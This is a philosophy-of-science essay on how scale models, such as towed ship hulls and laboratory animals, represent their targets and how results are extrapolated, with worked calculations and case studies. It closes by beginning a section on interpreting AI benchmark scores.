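C_F = 0.075/(log₁₀Re − 2)²

Re is the Reynolds number. The coefficient C_F is the frictional force divided by ½ρSV², where ρ is the density of the water. The formula gives a C_F of 0.00319 for the model and 0.00156 for the ship.

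Suppose the tank measures a total coefficient of 0.00550 for the model. Subtracting the model's friction leaves 0.00231, which the shipbuilder attributes to waves. At equal Froude numbers the wave coefficient is the same for model and ship, so she carries it over unchanged and adds the ship's friction:

0.00550 − 0.00319 + 0.00156 = 0.00387

Using the model's coefficient unchanged for the ship would overstate the ship's coefficient by 42 per cent. The table converts the coefficients into forces for a ship with 2,000 square metres of wetted hull and does not account for the difference between fresh and salt water.

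| | Model | Ship | Ship divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 20.4 N | 156,000 N | about 7,600 |
| Waves | 14.8 N | 231,000 N | 15,625 |
| Total | 35.2 N | 387,000 N | about 11,000 |

The wave force grows in proportion to the amount of water the hull displaces, so its factor is 25 cubed. The factor for friction is about half that. The factor of 11,000 for the total resistance holds only for this hull at this speed, because it depends on how much of the resistance comes from waves and how much from friction.

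A real hull is also rougher than a varnished model. A roughness allowance of 0.0004 (again invented) would raise the ship's coefficient to 0.00427.

The calculation assumes that all the drag left after subtracting friction comes from waves. But the ITTC line treats the hull much like a flat plate, and water flowing round a curved hull may cause more frictional drag than that. If it causes 15 per cent more, waves account for only 0.00183 of the model's measured coefficient of 0.00550, and the prediction for the ship falls by about 6 per cent, to 0.00363. The measurement is consistent with both calculations.

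### Similarity between model and target

Similarity alone cannot explain how a model represents its target, though this is perhaps the most natural account. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, and a ship resembles its model exactly as much as the model resembles the ship, but does not represent it. Ronald Giere therefore gave a larger role to the user, who proposes that the model is similar to the target in certain respects and to a certain degree, for a certain purpose. The user's proposal may be false, so a barrel can represent a ship, though badly.

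Michael Weisberg turned similarity into a score, adapting a formula from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In simplified form it is:

S = θf(M∩T) / [θf(M∩T) + αf(M−T) + βf(T−M)]

M is the set of the model's relevant features, and T is the set of the target's. M∩T contains the features they share, M−T those that only the model has, and T−M those that only the target has. The function f adds up the importance of the features in a set, and the Greek letters determine how much each kind of match or mismatch counts. Weisberg's full formula has separate terms for attributes, such as a hull's shape, and for mechanisms, such as the way the hull pushes water aside.

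Suppose the shipbuilder lists five features (shape, speed, Froude number, wave pattern and Reynolds number) and gives each a weight of 1. At 2 metres per second the model shares three of them with the ship and scores 3/(3 + 2 + 2), or 0.43. At 10 metres per second it shares only shape and speed and scores 0.25, so the better test gets the higher score. But if she doesn't know about the Froude number and lists only shape, speed and Reynolds number, the scores are 0.20 and 0.50, and she will tow the model at the wrong speed. The formula helps her compare tests once she knows which features matter, but she has to learn that from hydrodynamics.

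Near matches cause a further difficulty for Weisberg's account. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay whose Froude number was close but not equal to the real bay's, which strictly counts as a mismatch. Wendy Parker suggested counting the two numbers as a match if both fall within a stated interval, and Weisberg accepted that his account needs this. Nguyen and Frigg doubt that this works for features without a numerical scale, such as how rational a person is.

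Nguyen and Frigg's main objection to the similarity view is that the shipbuilder succeeds by making model and ship differ. She tows the model at a fifth of the ship's speed and multiplies the two parts of its resistance by very different factors. Defenders of similarity can reply that she changes the speed so that the wave patterns will match. Nguyen and Frigg concede this but think that "resemblance" is then only a label, attached after somebody has worked out the reasoning.

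The defenders have a better case for wave resistance than for friction. The model and the ship share a wave resistance coefficient, which is why the shipbuilder can use the model's value of 0.00231 for the ship unchanged. The shipbuilder gets the ship's friction coefficient of 0.00156 from a formula, not from the model, so no degree of likeness between the two hulls would justify it.

Similarity is also hard to check when nobody can inspect the target. Giere's favourite examples of models were road maps and James Watson's metal model of DNA. A traveller can compare a map with the countryside. But as Boon (2020) points out in *The role of disciplinary perspectives in an epistemology of scientific models*, it is hard to imagine comparing Watson's model with a molecule this way.

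### Representation as a licence to infer

On Mauricio Suárez's account, a model represents a target when its "representational force" points to the target and competent, informed users can draw specific conclusions about the target from it. The model need not resemble the target, and the conclusions need not be true. A user who followed this account would learn how people in her field reason with such models and reason the same way.

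Gabriele Contessa, whom Nguyen and Frigg quote, objects that Suárez's account leaves successful reasoning with models as mysterious as "soothsaying or divination". A competent shipbuilder infers 387,000 newtons and an incompetent one infers 880, but Suárez's two conditions don't include the knowledge that the incompetent shipbuilder lacks.

Zamora Bonilla, in *Models, representation, and idealization* (2025), defends a view close to Suárez's and replies that there is no general explanation of why models work. Different models work for different physical, mathematical or logical reasons, which scientists already investigate case by case. The claim that a model represents its target well is a conjecture, and scientists test it against the target. He even denies that anyone learns about the world from models. A student can learn chemistry from the periodic table only because generations of chemists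 tested the hypotheses behind it.

His reply is a good answer to the demand for a universal theory of representation. It helps the shipbuilder less, because she needs the reasons that apply to her own case, and Nguyen and Frigg are right that one can still ask for those. Contessa tried to give a more definite account, in which the user pairs each relevant object, property and relation in the model with exactly one in the target and draws inferences according to those pairings. But the Ising model of a magnet, in the form physicists use to study phase transitions, has infinitely many sites, so nobody can pair them one to one with the finitely many atoms in a piece of iron.

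In 1997 R. I. G. Hughes divided reasoning with a model into three steps, which Wenmackers and Vanpoucke (2013) summarise in *Models and Simulations in Material Science*. In *denotation*, the user decides which element of the model stands for which feature of the world. In *demonstration*, she works out a result inside the model. In *interpretation*, she translates that result back into a statement about the world, using the relations she set up in the first step.

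Wenmackers and Vanpoucke describe a case in which translating the model's result into a claim about the real system looks easy. Researchers wanted to know the angle at which DNA strands stand on a diamond surface, because only strands that point away from the surface can bind a patient's DNA. They measured how the surface changed the polarisation of light and fitted an optical model with three layers, which were diamond, organic material and vacuum. From the fit they calculated the average angle of the bases, the flat units along each strand, and took its complement as the strand's tilt. For strands eight bases long, the result was 45 degrees.

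The key here is almost the identity, so 45 degrees in the model becomes 45 degrees on the diamond. This translation still assumes that the bases lie at right angles to the strand and that three layers are enough. The researchers gave no margin of error because the calculations were too complex, and Wenmackers and Vanpoucke argue that a margin alone wouldn't have settled whether to trust the result.

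Hughes's third step is too simple for the ship if it only reverses the first. A shipbuilder who lets the model's resistance stand for the ship's, and then reads that relation backwards, will assign the ship the model's 35 newtons. But Hughes offered the three steps as a guide to examining models and did not claim to have defined representation. The steps allow the interpretation to include a calculation as long as Froude's.

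Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object to Zamora Bonilla's version of the three steps. They think it tacitly relies on denotation, a relation between model and world that a purely inferential account should do without. Zamora Bonilla answers that the first step is an inference like the others, from claims about the target to claims about the model. In the tank, the shipbuilder infers from the ship's speed of 10 metres per second that the model should go at 2. He thinks the whole cycle needs justifying, including this first step. That is useful practical advice, because if she tows the model at the wrong speed, correct calculations afterwards won't fix the error.

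### Denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation

Nguyen and Frigg's own account gives the translation a step to itself. They call it DEKI, after its four parts.

The model must *denote* the target, as a name denotes a person. A model of a ship that nobody builds denotes nothing, but it is still a ship model because its makers interpret its parts as parts of a ship. Interpretation matters more when the model looks nothing like its subject. For example, the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks in which water represented money. A litre might represent a million units of the model's currency.

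The model must also *exemplify* certain features, which means that it has them and its users treat it as a sample of them. A swatch in a paint shop exemplifies royal blue, but not its shape or weight. The hull exemplifies its resistance in the tank, but it wouldn't if it were on display in a travel agent's window.

*Keying-up* converts the exemplified features Z₁, …, Zₘ into other features Y₁, …, Yₗ:

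K({Z₁, …, Zₘ}) = {Y₁, …, Yₗ}

For the ship, Z is the model's wave resistance, 14.8 newtons, Y is the ship's, 231,000 newtons, and K multiplies Z by the ratio of the ship's displacement to the model's. Finally, in *imputation*, the user claims that the target, here the ship, has at least one of the features Y. If the claim is false, the model represents the ship inaccurately.

Keys differ widely. On litmus paper, red stands for acidity by a convention that chemists have to learn. Many mechanical models need what Nguyen and Frigg call a *limit key*. They imagine a stunt planner who has to get a car across a half-open drawbridge. She treats the car as a ball in a vacuum and calculates the lowest speed at which it clears the gap:

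v = √(gl(1 − cos α)/sin 2α)

Here l is the length of the bridge and α is the angle of its two arms. If we choose a 60-metre bridge open at 45 degrees, the speed is 13.1 metres per second, or 47 kilometres an hour. The path of a ball in air approaches its path in a vacuum as air resistance shrinks towards zero, so the vacuum result should be nearly right for a heavy car at this speed.

The formula gives the lowest speed that works without air resistance, so a car that leaves the edge at exactly that speed will fall slightly short, which could kill the driver. The planner's key should therefore be "at least 13.1, plus a margin". The car's length matters more than air resistance, because a typical car has about 2.7 metres between its front and rear wheels, far too much to treat as close to zero when the gap is 17.6 metres wide. Nguyen and Frigg accept that each false assumption would need its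 own limit, that nobody can list them all, and that scientists rely instead on judgement and background knowledge.

One objection to DEKI is that a key is only Giere's similarity under another name. Nguyen and Frigg reply that some keys depend on resemblance but others, such as the one for litmus paper, do not.

A more serious complaint is that DEKI doesn't include any keys. Nguyen and Frigg describe K as a blank for the users of each model to fill in, and they think no philosophical account could fill it for everyone. The shipbuilder still has to get the key from Froude. Nguyen and Frigg are therefore closer to Zamora Bonilla than the dispute suggests, since both sides leave the content of the translation to the sciences. The practical advantage of DEKI is that it has a place for the key. A user who has to write the key down can't apply the tank's 0.00550 to the ship without noticing the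 assumption.

### Judging a model for a stated use

How accurate a key needs to be depends on what it is used for. Parker, in *Model Evaluation* (2020), develops the view that people should judge models by their *adequacy for purpose*. In her sense, adequacy depends on how well a model matches its target, who is using it, by what method and in what circumstances.

Suppose the shipbuilder only wants to know which of two hulls with the same wetted area has less resistance. Their models have resistance coefficients of 0.00550 and 0.00530. Using these coefficients unchanged for the ships would give resistances too inaccurate for choosing an engine, but it ranks the hulls correctly because the error in the friction is the same for both.

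The crude key can even rank hulls in the wrong order if their wetted areas differ. Suppose a second hull has 10 per cent more wetted area than the original but makes smaller waves, so that its wave force in the tank is 13.2 newtons instead of 14.8. The second model has slightly more total resistance, 35.6 newtons against 35.2, but after proper scaling the second full-size ship has less, about 378,000 newtons against 387,000. Friction makes up a larger share of the resistance in the tank than at sea, so the tank test exaggerates the effect of the extra area. The shipbuilder therefore has to specify the purpose more precisely, as ranking hulls of equal wetted area.

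One worry about this approach is that a model's defenders need never admit a failure, because a model that fails at one thing is nearly always adequate for something else. If the ship turns out too slow, for example, the people who ran the tank test can say they only ever meant it to rank hulls.

The worry is justified when people choose the purpose after seeing the result. It has less force when they write the purpose down beforehand with a tolerance, such as predicting the power needed at 10 metres per second to within 5 per cent, because a model can plainly fail to meet it. Judging by purpose can also lead people to reject a model for a particular use. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses CMIP6, an international collection of climate models. Climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating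 some other variables.

Such judgements are harder when direct evidence is scarce. *Simulation and adequacy for purpose* (2022) argues that a single simulation may not be enough then, but that a suitable collection of models can still advance understanding and help researchers develop better models.

A different problem arises when one group produces a result and another uses it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor tool for evaluating data. She is criticising the extension of the view to data models, but the same problem could arise with a towing tank. If its operators publish total coefficients without the areas and speeds, a later reader who wants to compare hulls of different areas can't tell whether the coefficients suit her purpose.

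### Checking a key

The shipbuilder can test parts of her key without building a ship. Froude towed planks of various lengths through a tank in Torquay, some bare and others coated with varnish, paraffin wax or tin foil. A plank makes hardly any waves, so its resistance is nearly all friction, and he could derive the friction formula from measurements that didn't depend on any particular hull. Applying the formula to a ship is still a long extrapolation, because his planks were much shorter than a ship.

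She can also test the key on models of different sizes. If the simple calculation is right, a 2-metre version of the same hull, towed at 1.41 metres per second to keep the Froude number the same, should have a total coefficient of 0.00619. If the curved hull adds 15 per cent to the friction, it should be 0.00630. Both versions of the key gave the same result for the 4-metre model, so she needs a second size to tell them apart. Her tank measurements must be accurate to better than 1 per cent.

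The key also has to suit the conditions of use. This one applies only to a ship in deep, calm water, because a ship in a shallow channel makes different waves.

The most direct check is a full-scale trial. In the early 1870s Froude had one naval vessel tow another, HMS *Greyhound*, so that the pull on the tow rope would show the ship's resistance without a propeller. The resistance rose with speed much as his model tests had predicted, but it was somewhat higher throughout. He attributed the difference to the ship's copper-covered bottom, which was rougher than varnish.

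Builders more often run a new ship under its own power and measure the power delivered to the propeller, which tests several assumptions at once. With the roughness allowance, the constructed ship needs 4.27 megawatts to overcome its resistance at 10 metres per second. If 70 per cent of the delivered power does useful work, the measured power should be 6.1 megawatts. If it is 6.5 megawatts instead, the propeller may be only 66 per cent efficient, the roughness allowance may have needed to be 0.00068 rather than 0.0004, or a current may have slowed the ship. Runs in both directions would correct for a steady current, and a separate test of the propeller would help determine its efficiency.

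If the builder raises the allowance to 0.00068, her key will reproduce the trial exactly, whatever caused the discrepancy. To test the new allowance, she has to use it to predict another ship's power before that ship's trial.

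## Extrapolating from laboratory stand-ins such as animals

Shipbuilders can use formulas from hydrodynamics to scale up the resistance measured on a towed model hull. A pharmacologist who tests a drug on mice as stand-ins for patients has no comparable formulas for extrapolating from the mice to the patients. She can adjust the dose for body size, but no calculation guarantees that a human liver will break the drug down as a mouse's does.

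The philosopher Francesco Guala separates two questions about a study that uses a stand-in. *Internal validity* concerns whether its conclusion is right about what the researchers experimented on, and *external validity* concerns whether the conclusion also holds for the target. Peschard (2010) draws the line more sharply in *Is Simulation an Epistemic Substitute for Experimentation?* She holds that if the published result describes a drug's effect on rats, the experiment was about rats, and the effect on humans was only the motivation for doing it. On her description, a rat experiment can be entirely successful even if the drug does nothing for patients, so its success leaves open whether to give them the drug.

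### Choosing a stand-in

Biologists often choose a species because it makes one thing easy to study. The physiologist August Krogh held that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. He and Christian Bohr studied breathing in tortoises because a tortoise's windpipe divides high in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Later physiologists used the squid because one of its nerve fibres is unusually large.

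A *model organism*, in the fuller sense, is a species that many laboratories use, with standard strains, databases and established methods. (AI researchers have borrowed the term for AI systems they deliberately build with a flaw.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reproduces a list of twenty criteria biologists use to choose an organism, including supply, cost, training, previous use and community support. Only two of the twenty, comparative and translational potential, directly concern whether the results will carry over to other species. The fruit fly owed its early success to its small size and rapid breeding, and perhaps to a seasonal cycle that suited the academic year.

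Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argued in 1997 that species chosen because they are easy to experiment on tend to lack common features of living things, such as complicated life cycles. A biologist who knew only these species would underestimate how much development varies between species.

Standardising the animals involves a similar trade-off. Breeding mice to be nearly identical makes the results vary less, so an experiment needs fewer mice. A common rule is that each group needs about 16σ²/δ² animals for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ, where σ is the standard deviation. To detect a difference of 10 units, a researcher needs 64 mice per group if σ is 20, but only 16 if σ is 10. However, those 16 mice may all share one set of genes, and a drug tested on them may work only in animals with those genes. Some laboratories now deliberately expose mice to microbes again, because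 results from very clean animals may not hold in patients. Neuroscientists have also tried to let laboratory animals behave more naturally, but this requires new equipment and standard procedures, which also limit what the animals can do.

How closely a stand-in must resemble its target, and in what respects, depends on its use. Bolker distinguishes a *surrogate*, which substitutes for a particular target, from an *exemplar*, which represents a whole group. A mouse used to test a drug for people is a surrogate and has to respond to the drug as people would. A zebrafish embryo used to study how vertebrates develop is an exemplar, so the results should hold for vertebrates generally, not only for zebrafish and humans. Some laboratory animals are neither. Laboratories once used rabbits, and later frogs, as pregnancy tests because the animals reacted to human hormones. The frog served as an instrument,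 so the test did not depend on frog pregnancy resembling human pregnancy. Researchers also study naked mole rats because they resist cancer, hoping to learn from how they differ from humans.

### Whether shared material gives experiments an advantage

A mouse is at least made of flesh and blood like a patient, unlike a computer simulation. Guala and the historian of economics Mary Morgan argue that such material similarity gives experiments an advantage over simulations. They hold that the causes at work in a laboratory experiment are of the same material kind as those in the target, whereas a simulation corresponds to its target only in form. Morgan concludes in *Experiments versus models* that experiments therefore allow stronger inferences back to the world. Her examples come from economics, where the people in the laboratory are the same kind of thing as the people in a market.

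This should matter, Guala adds, because someone building a simulation has to write down how the target works and may get it wrong, while an experimenter who has a piece of the target can study it without knowing how it works. When Ernest Rutherford fired particles at gold foil, he didn't need a theory of gold to assume that other gold would behave the same way.

Wendy Parker replied that a stand-in needs to resemble its target in the respects relevant to the question, and that being made of the same material doesn't ensure this. She noted that a laboratory model of the atmosphere can be made of real air and water and still be a worse guide to tomorrow's weather than a computer simulation. Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, also rejects the appeal to material. He thinks experiments and simulations differ in the kind of background knowledge that researchers use to argue for external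 validity.

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, supports Parker with a case in which researchers used one set of bacteria to study two quite different targets. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell, and they have been evolving in flasks ever since. After 10,000 generations, three of the twelve had mutation rates about a hundred times higher than at the start. Genes that raise the mutation rate had spread because they happened to be linked to useful mutations, and bacteria that reproduce without sex can't separate the two. The researchers suggested that the same thing might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. This inference does rely on the bacteria being materially similar, since the disease-causing ones belong to the same species as those in the flasks or to a close relative.

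The second inference was about fossils. In one flask, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, rose by more than 25 per cent over the next 100, and then stayed level for another 300. Lenski's group proposed that rare, useful mutations sweeping through a population might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. They stated two conditions: the population must have used up its existing variation in fitness, and useful mutations must be rare enough to arrive one at a time. Neither condition concerns what the organisms are made of, so a palaeontologist who doubts the inference would need to know whether ancient populations met the conditions, and would learn little from their chemical similarity to *E. coli*.

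Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, agrees that material is the wrong thing to look at but still defends experiments. She notes that a tyre and a ball can both be made of rubber and yet behave differently. We can infer from one piece of gold to another, she argues, because both belong to a kind whose members share many properties, including ones nobody has examined yet. Similarly, someone who wants to know the density of green jadeite should weigh lavender jadeite rather than green nephrite, because lavender jadeite is the same mineral, even though the nephrite looks more similar.

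Roush claims that an experiment beats a simulation when other things are equal. She therefore thinks the weather example proves little. In her view, a good simulation may outdo the experiments that anyone can perform today, but that is no reason to think it would outdo a comparable experiment that nobody can perform yet. She may well be right, but her claim is not much use to pharmacologists, who have to choose among the experiments they can do. Gold is also an unusually easy case, because chemists already know that gold atoms are alike in most respects that matter. Mice and people are both mammals, but they may or may not be of one kind as far as a new drug is concerned.

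### Organisms as samples

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie argue that biologists usually treat a fruit fly as a specimen of a wider class of organisms and generalise from it to the class. By contrast, someone who applies Volterra's equations to a fishery constructed the equations herself, knows what is in them, and compares their features with those of the fish. *Are Model Organisms Theoretical Models?* adds that a theoretical model serves to draw out what follows from assumptions already made about the target, and so does not involve the inductive step that animal research needs.

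A specimen can be unrepresentative, so the biologist needs grounds for generalising. Levy and Currie describe two, the first of which they call circumstantial evidence. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid to work out how a nerve impulse travels. Other researchers had already found that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and even algae. These similarities didn't prove that the detailed mechanism was the same in all of them, but they made a large difference less likely.

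The second ground for extrapolating is shared ancestry. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a living colossal squid, which weighs up to half a ton and lives in the deep ocean, so Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated it from smaller squid of the same family. If the living relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid has probably kept it. Rosa and Seibel's estimate implied that the animal needs much less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, and they concluded that it ambushes its prey rather than chasing it.

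Shared ancestry supports some inferences better than others. Basic biological processes, such as cell division, tend to evolve slowly, which is why biologists could apply what they learned about heredity in flies to cats and silkworms. But what happens to a drug in the liver may depend on a few enzymes that differ even between rats and mice. Among bacteria, genes also pass between unrelated cells, so ancestry is a less reliable guide.

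The opposing view is that organisms represent their targets in the same way as other scientific models. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, defends this view with the DEKI account, in which a key translates the model's features into claims about the target. He distinguishes broad keys, which contain general assumptions about how a species relates to its targets, from local keys, which link one particular property to another. Only a local key can justify a claim that the organism is accurate. A long record of success with fruit flies in genetics therefore does not by itself justify drawing conclusions from them about sleep.

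In practice, the two sides ask for much the same evidence, and both must gather it case by case. Levy and Currie also allow that an organism can serve as a theoretical model. For example, in the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles under different regimes to study selection between groups, and he did not think his results applied especially to beetles.

The word "sample" can also mislead, because it suggests a statistician's random sample. Pollsters can calculate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a poll of 1,000 voters because they draw the voters at random. Nobody draws laboratory mice at random from all mammals, so testing 1,000 mice gives a precise result for one strain in one set of cages, but no margin of error for applying that result to people.

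Researchers can stop considering the target that a laboratory animal stands in for. Nordmann (2006), in *Collapse of Distance*, discusses the onco mouse, which is genetically engineered to develop cancer. In his account, researchers treat the mouse's disease as the thing to control and cure, and the question of what it represents comes up only when clinical research begins.

### The extrapolator's circle

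To extrapolate a drug's effects from rats to people, a researcher needs to know that rats resemble people in the relevant respects. But if she knew enough about people to establish that, it seems she would already know how the drug affects them and would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this basic difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

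His solution is to compare only part of the mechanisms. The researcher first works out, stage by stage, how the cause leads to the effect in the animal. She then compares the animal with humans at the stages where they are most likely to differ, and can ignore the stages she has good reason to think are the same.

She can often skip other stages too. If every route from cause to effect passes through one late stage, an earlier difference between the species can affect the outcome only by changing that stage, so comparing the species there also covers the stages before it.

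One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant, so a toxicologist has to decide which animal better predicts its effect in humans. In the liver, enzymes turn the poison into a reactive form that can bind to DNA, and other enzymes neutralise that form before it does damage. To use invented figures, if both animals convert half of a dose into the reactive form, but rats neutralise 60 per cent of it and mice 98 per cent, then 20 per cent of the dose is left to bind to DNA in the rat and 1 per cent in the mouse.

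The species differ largely in how well they neutralise aflatoxin's reactive form, and human liver is more like the rat's in this respect. Researchers could establish this from human tissue, without giving anyone aflatoxin. They could also look for damaged DNA, a later stage that reflects both conversion to the reactive form and neutralisation. The comparison favours the rat as a model for humans, and researchers can make it without already knowing whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

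This gets the researcher out of the circle only if she has the mechanism roughly right. If the substance also caused cancer by an unknown route that bypassed the damaged DNA, the shortcut would fail. The comparison is also better for establishing that a substance does harm than how much, because the size of the effect depends on every later stage as well. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, may not apply outside the laboratory, and sometimes leads researchers to predict the opposite of what happens. They concluded that such knowledge can reduce the problem of extrapolation but not solve it, which seems a fair verdict on Steel's method. The method works best for well-studied poisons and is less useful for new drugs, which are usually not well studied.

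### Reweighting a result for a different population

Sometimes the laboratory and the target differ in a known way that researchers can measure. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result can then be recalculated for the target. Their simplest *transport formula* is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment, and z is the group a person belongs to. The notation do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who takes it. The sum runs over all the groups, and an asterisk marks a probability in the target population. The researchers weight each group's experimental result by that group's share of the target population.

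Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in younger patients and 10 points in older ones. The laboratory sample is 80 per cent young, and the target population is 80 per cent old.

| | Share of young | Share of old | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sample | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points |
| Target population | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points |

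Quoting the laboratory's average would overstate the benefit by nearly half of the reported 26 points, even though the experiment contained no mistake.

The calculation assumes that the effect within each group is the same in both places. If younger patients in the target usually have a second illness that halves their benefit, the true average is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10, or 11 points. An analyst could not detect this from the laboratory data. The formula also needs results for every group. If a fifth of the target is pregnant women and the experiment included none, the analyst has no figure for them and has to guess or leave the total unknown.

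Reweighting can make a correct answer wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine two cities in which researchers recorded people's language skills but not their ages. Skill is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment's effect. If people in the second city are the same ages but learn the language earlier, the shares of people with high and low skill will differ between the cities, while the treatment's effect will be the same. If the figures above were for high and low skill instead of old and young, the reweighted answer would be 14 points, but the true one would still be 26. Researchers therefore need to know why the shares differ, which they can't learn from the shares alone.

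The formula is most useful for going from one group of people to another, such as from the volunteers in a trial to the patients in a clinic. Going from animals to people requires a much stronger assumption, that a mouse and a person with the same value of z respond identically, whatever else differs between them. Finding a z for which this is true, perhaps the amount of damaged DNA in the liver, is the same task as Steel's comparison of mechanisms.

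### The same data on inflammation, read two ways

Drugs meant to calm inflammation in critically ill patients had repeatedly failed in trials, and Junhee Seok and colleagues wondered whether the mouse models were the reason. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013) reports how they measured changes in gene activity in the white blood cells of patients with burns or other serious injuries, and of volunteers given a bacterial toxin, and compared them with the changes in mouse versions of the same conditions. They found hardly any relation, with the changes in mice accounting for between 0 and 10 per cent of the variation in the human changes.

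Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa then reanalysed the same datasets. Their 2015 paper had almost the same title, with "greatly" in place of "poorly". They reported correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 between the species, and found that 77 to 93 per cent of the genes had changed in the same direction.

Most of the disagreement comes from which genes each team counted. Seok's team took the genes that had changed significantly in humans and looked at the corresponding mouse genes, whether or not those had changed significantly. Takao and Miyakawa kept only genes that had changed significantly in both species. An invented example shows how much this choice alone can change the result. In the example, 1,000 genes change significantly in patients. In mice, 200 of these also change significantly, 85 per cent of them in the same direction as in patients, and the other 800 move up or down at random.

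| Genes counted | Changed in the same direction |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 that changed in humans | 170 + 400 = 570, or 57% |
| The 200 that changed in both | 170, or 85% |

The first analyst finds the mouse little better than a coin toss, and the second finds it impressive.

The choice of statistic widened the gap. Seok's team reported R², the square of the correlation, while Takao and Miyakawa reported a rank correlation without squaring it. An R² of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, which is still below 0.43 but closer to it than 0.1 is.

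Takao and Miyakawa's selection did not create the agreement they found. If the two species responded independently, genes that changed in both would change in the same direction only about half the time. So people and mice do share part of their response to injury. But the selection excluded genes that changed in people and not in mice, and any test of whether mice "greatly mimic" the human disease should include them.

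Neither analysis shows a researcher who has found something in a mouse whether to expect it in patients. For that, she needs to start from the genes that changed in mice. If 600 genes had changed in the example's mice, only the 170 that also changed in the same direction in patients, or 28 per cent, would be good leads. That might be enough for choosing what to study next but too little for choosing a drug. The mice in Seok's comparison also came from a single inbred strain, so even a complete count would not show how well other mice would have matched patients.

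### From animal tests to approved treatments

A broader way to judge animal research is to follow treatments from the laboratory to the clinic. Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues did this in a 2024 *PLOS Biology* review that combined 122 earlier reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases.

| Stage reached | Share of the 367 | Approximate number | Median time from animal study |
|---|---|---|---|
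| Any study in humans | 50% | 184 | 5 years |
| Randomised controlled trial | 40% | 147 | 7 years |
| Regulatory approval | 5% | 18 | 10 years |

They also found that positive results in animals and in human studies agreed 86 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the 5 per cent figure, which is a share of all the treatments, including the half that nobody had tried in people. The 86 per cent covers only treatments with both animal and human results, and companies and doctors presumably chose the more promising treatments to test in people. A "positive" human study may also be small and early, and regulators ask for much more evidence.

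So 5 per cent isn't the rate at which animals correctly predict what happens in people. A treatment can stall because a company runs out of money, a rival drug is better, or it works but has intolerable side effects. Others may not have had time, since approval took a median of ten years. About one in eight of the treatments that reached a randomised trial won approval, and some of the rest probably failed because of how the trial was designed. Ineichen and his colleagues suspected weaknesses in the design of both animal studies and early clinical trials.

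Many failures blamed on differences between species may have begun with the animal experiment itself. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Researchers commonly test drugs for it in mice that carry a faulty human gene, and they had reported that several drugs prolonged the animals' lives. In 2008, Sean Scott and colleagues published the results of retesting these and other drugs, more than 70 in all, in 221 studies using 18,000 mice. None of the drugs had a statistically significant effect on survival, although the same tests easily detected that female mice live longer than males. If these results are right, the earlier successes were mostly noise, and there was no effect in mice to extrapolate to humans.

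Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidate drugs work in mice, and that experiments detect 8 of them. With sound methods, about 5 per cent of the 90 useless drugs will also appear to work by chance, which adds 4 or 5. If researchers know which mice got the drug and judge those mice a little generously, the false positives might rise to 20 per cent, or 18 drugs. Only 8 of the 26 apparent successes would then be real, and the other 18 would fail in patients even if people responded exactly as mice do.

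Assigning animals to groups at random, hiding the groups from whoever measures the outcome, and using enough animals would all reduce the false positives, but they would not remove a real difference between a mouse's liver and a person's. Choosing a better species could reduce that difference, but it would not prevent false positives caused by poor experimental methods.

Both problems can affect the same drug. NXY-059 reduced brain damage in animals after a stroke, but a trial with more than 3,000 patients, published in 2007, found no benefit. The following year, Malcolm Macleod and colleagues reviewed the animal experiments and found that the more rigorous ones had reported smaller effects. Those experiments still showed some benefit, so weak experiments may explain only part of the failure. The drug could also have failed because of a difference between species, or because stroke patients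 are mostly old, often have other illnesses, and may wait hours for treatment. A rigorous experiment on old animals with high blood pressure, treated after the same delay as the patients, would help to separate these explanations.

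## What an AI test score measures

A published experiment on mice normally states the strain, the dose and the number of animals, but news of an AI test often gives only the names of the model and the benchmark, and a percentage. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. To treat the percentage as evidence of an ability such as reasoning, a reader has to know what system the testers ran, how they turned its responses into a number, and which assumptions connect that number to the ability.

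### The AI model and its harness

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The tasks are turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline, and is not the share of games won. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level.

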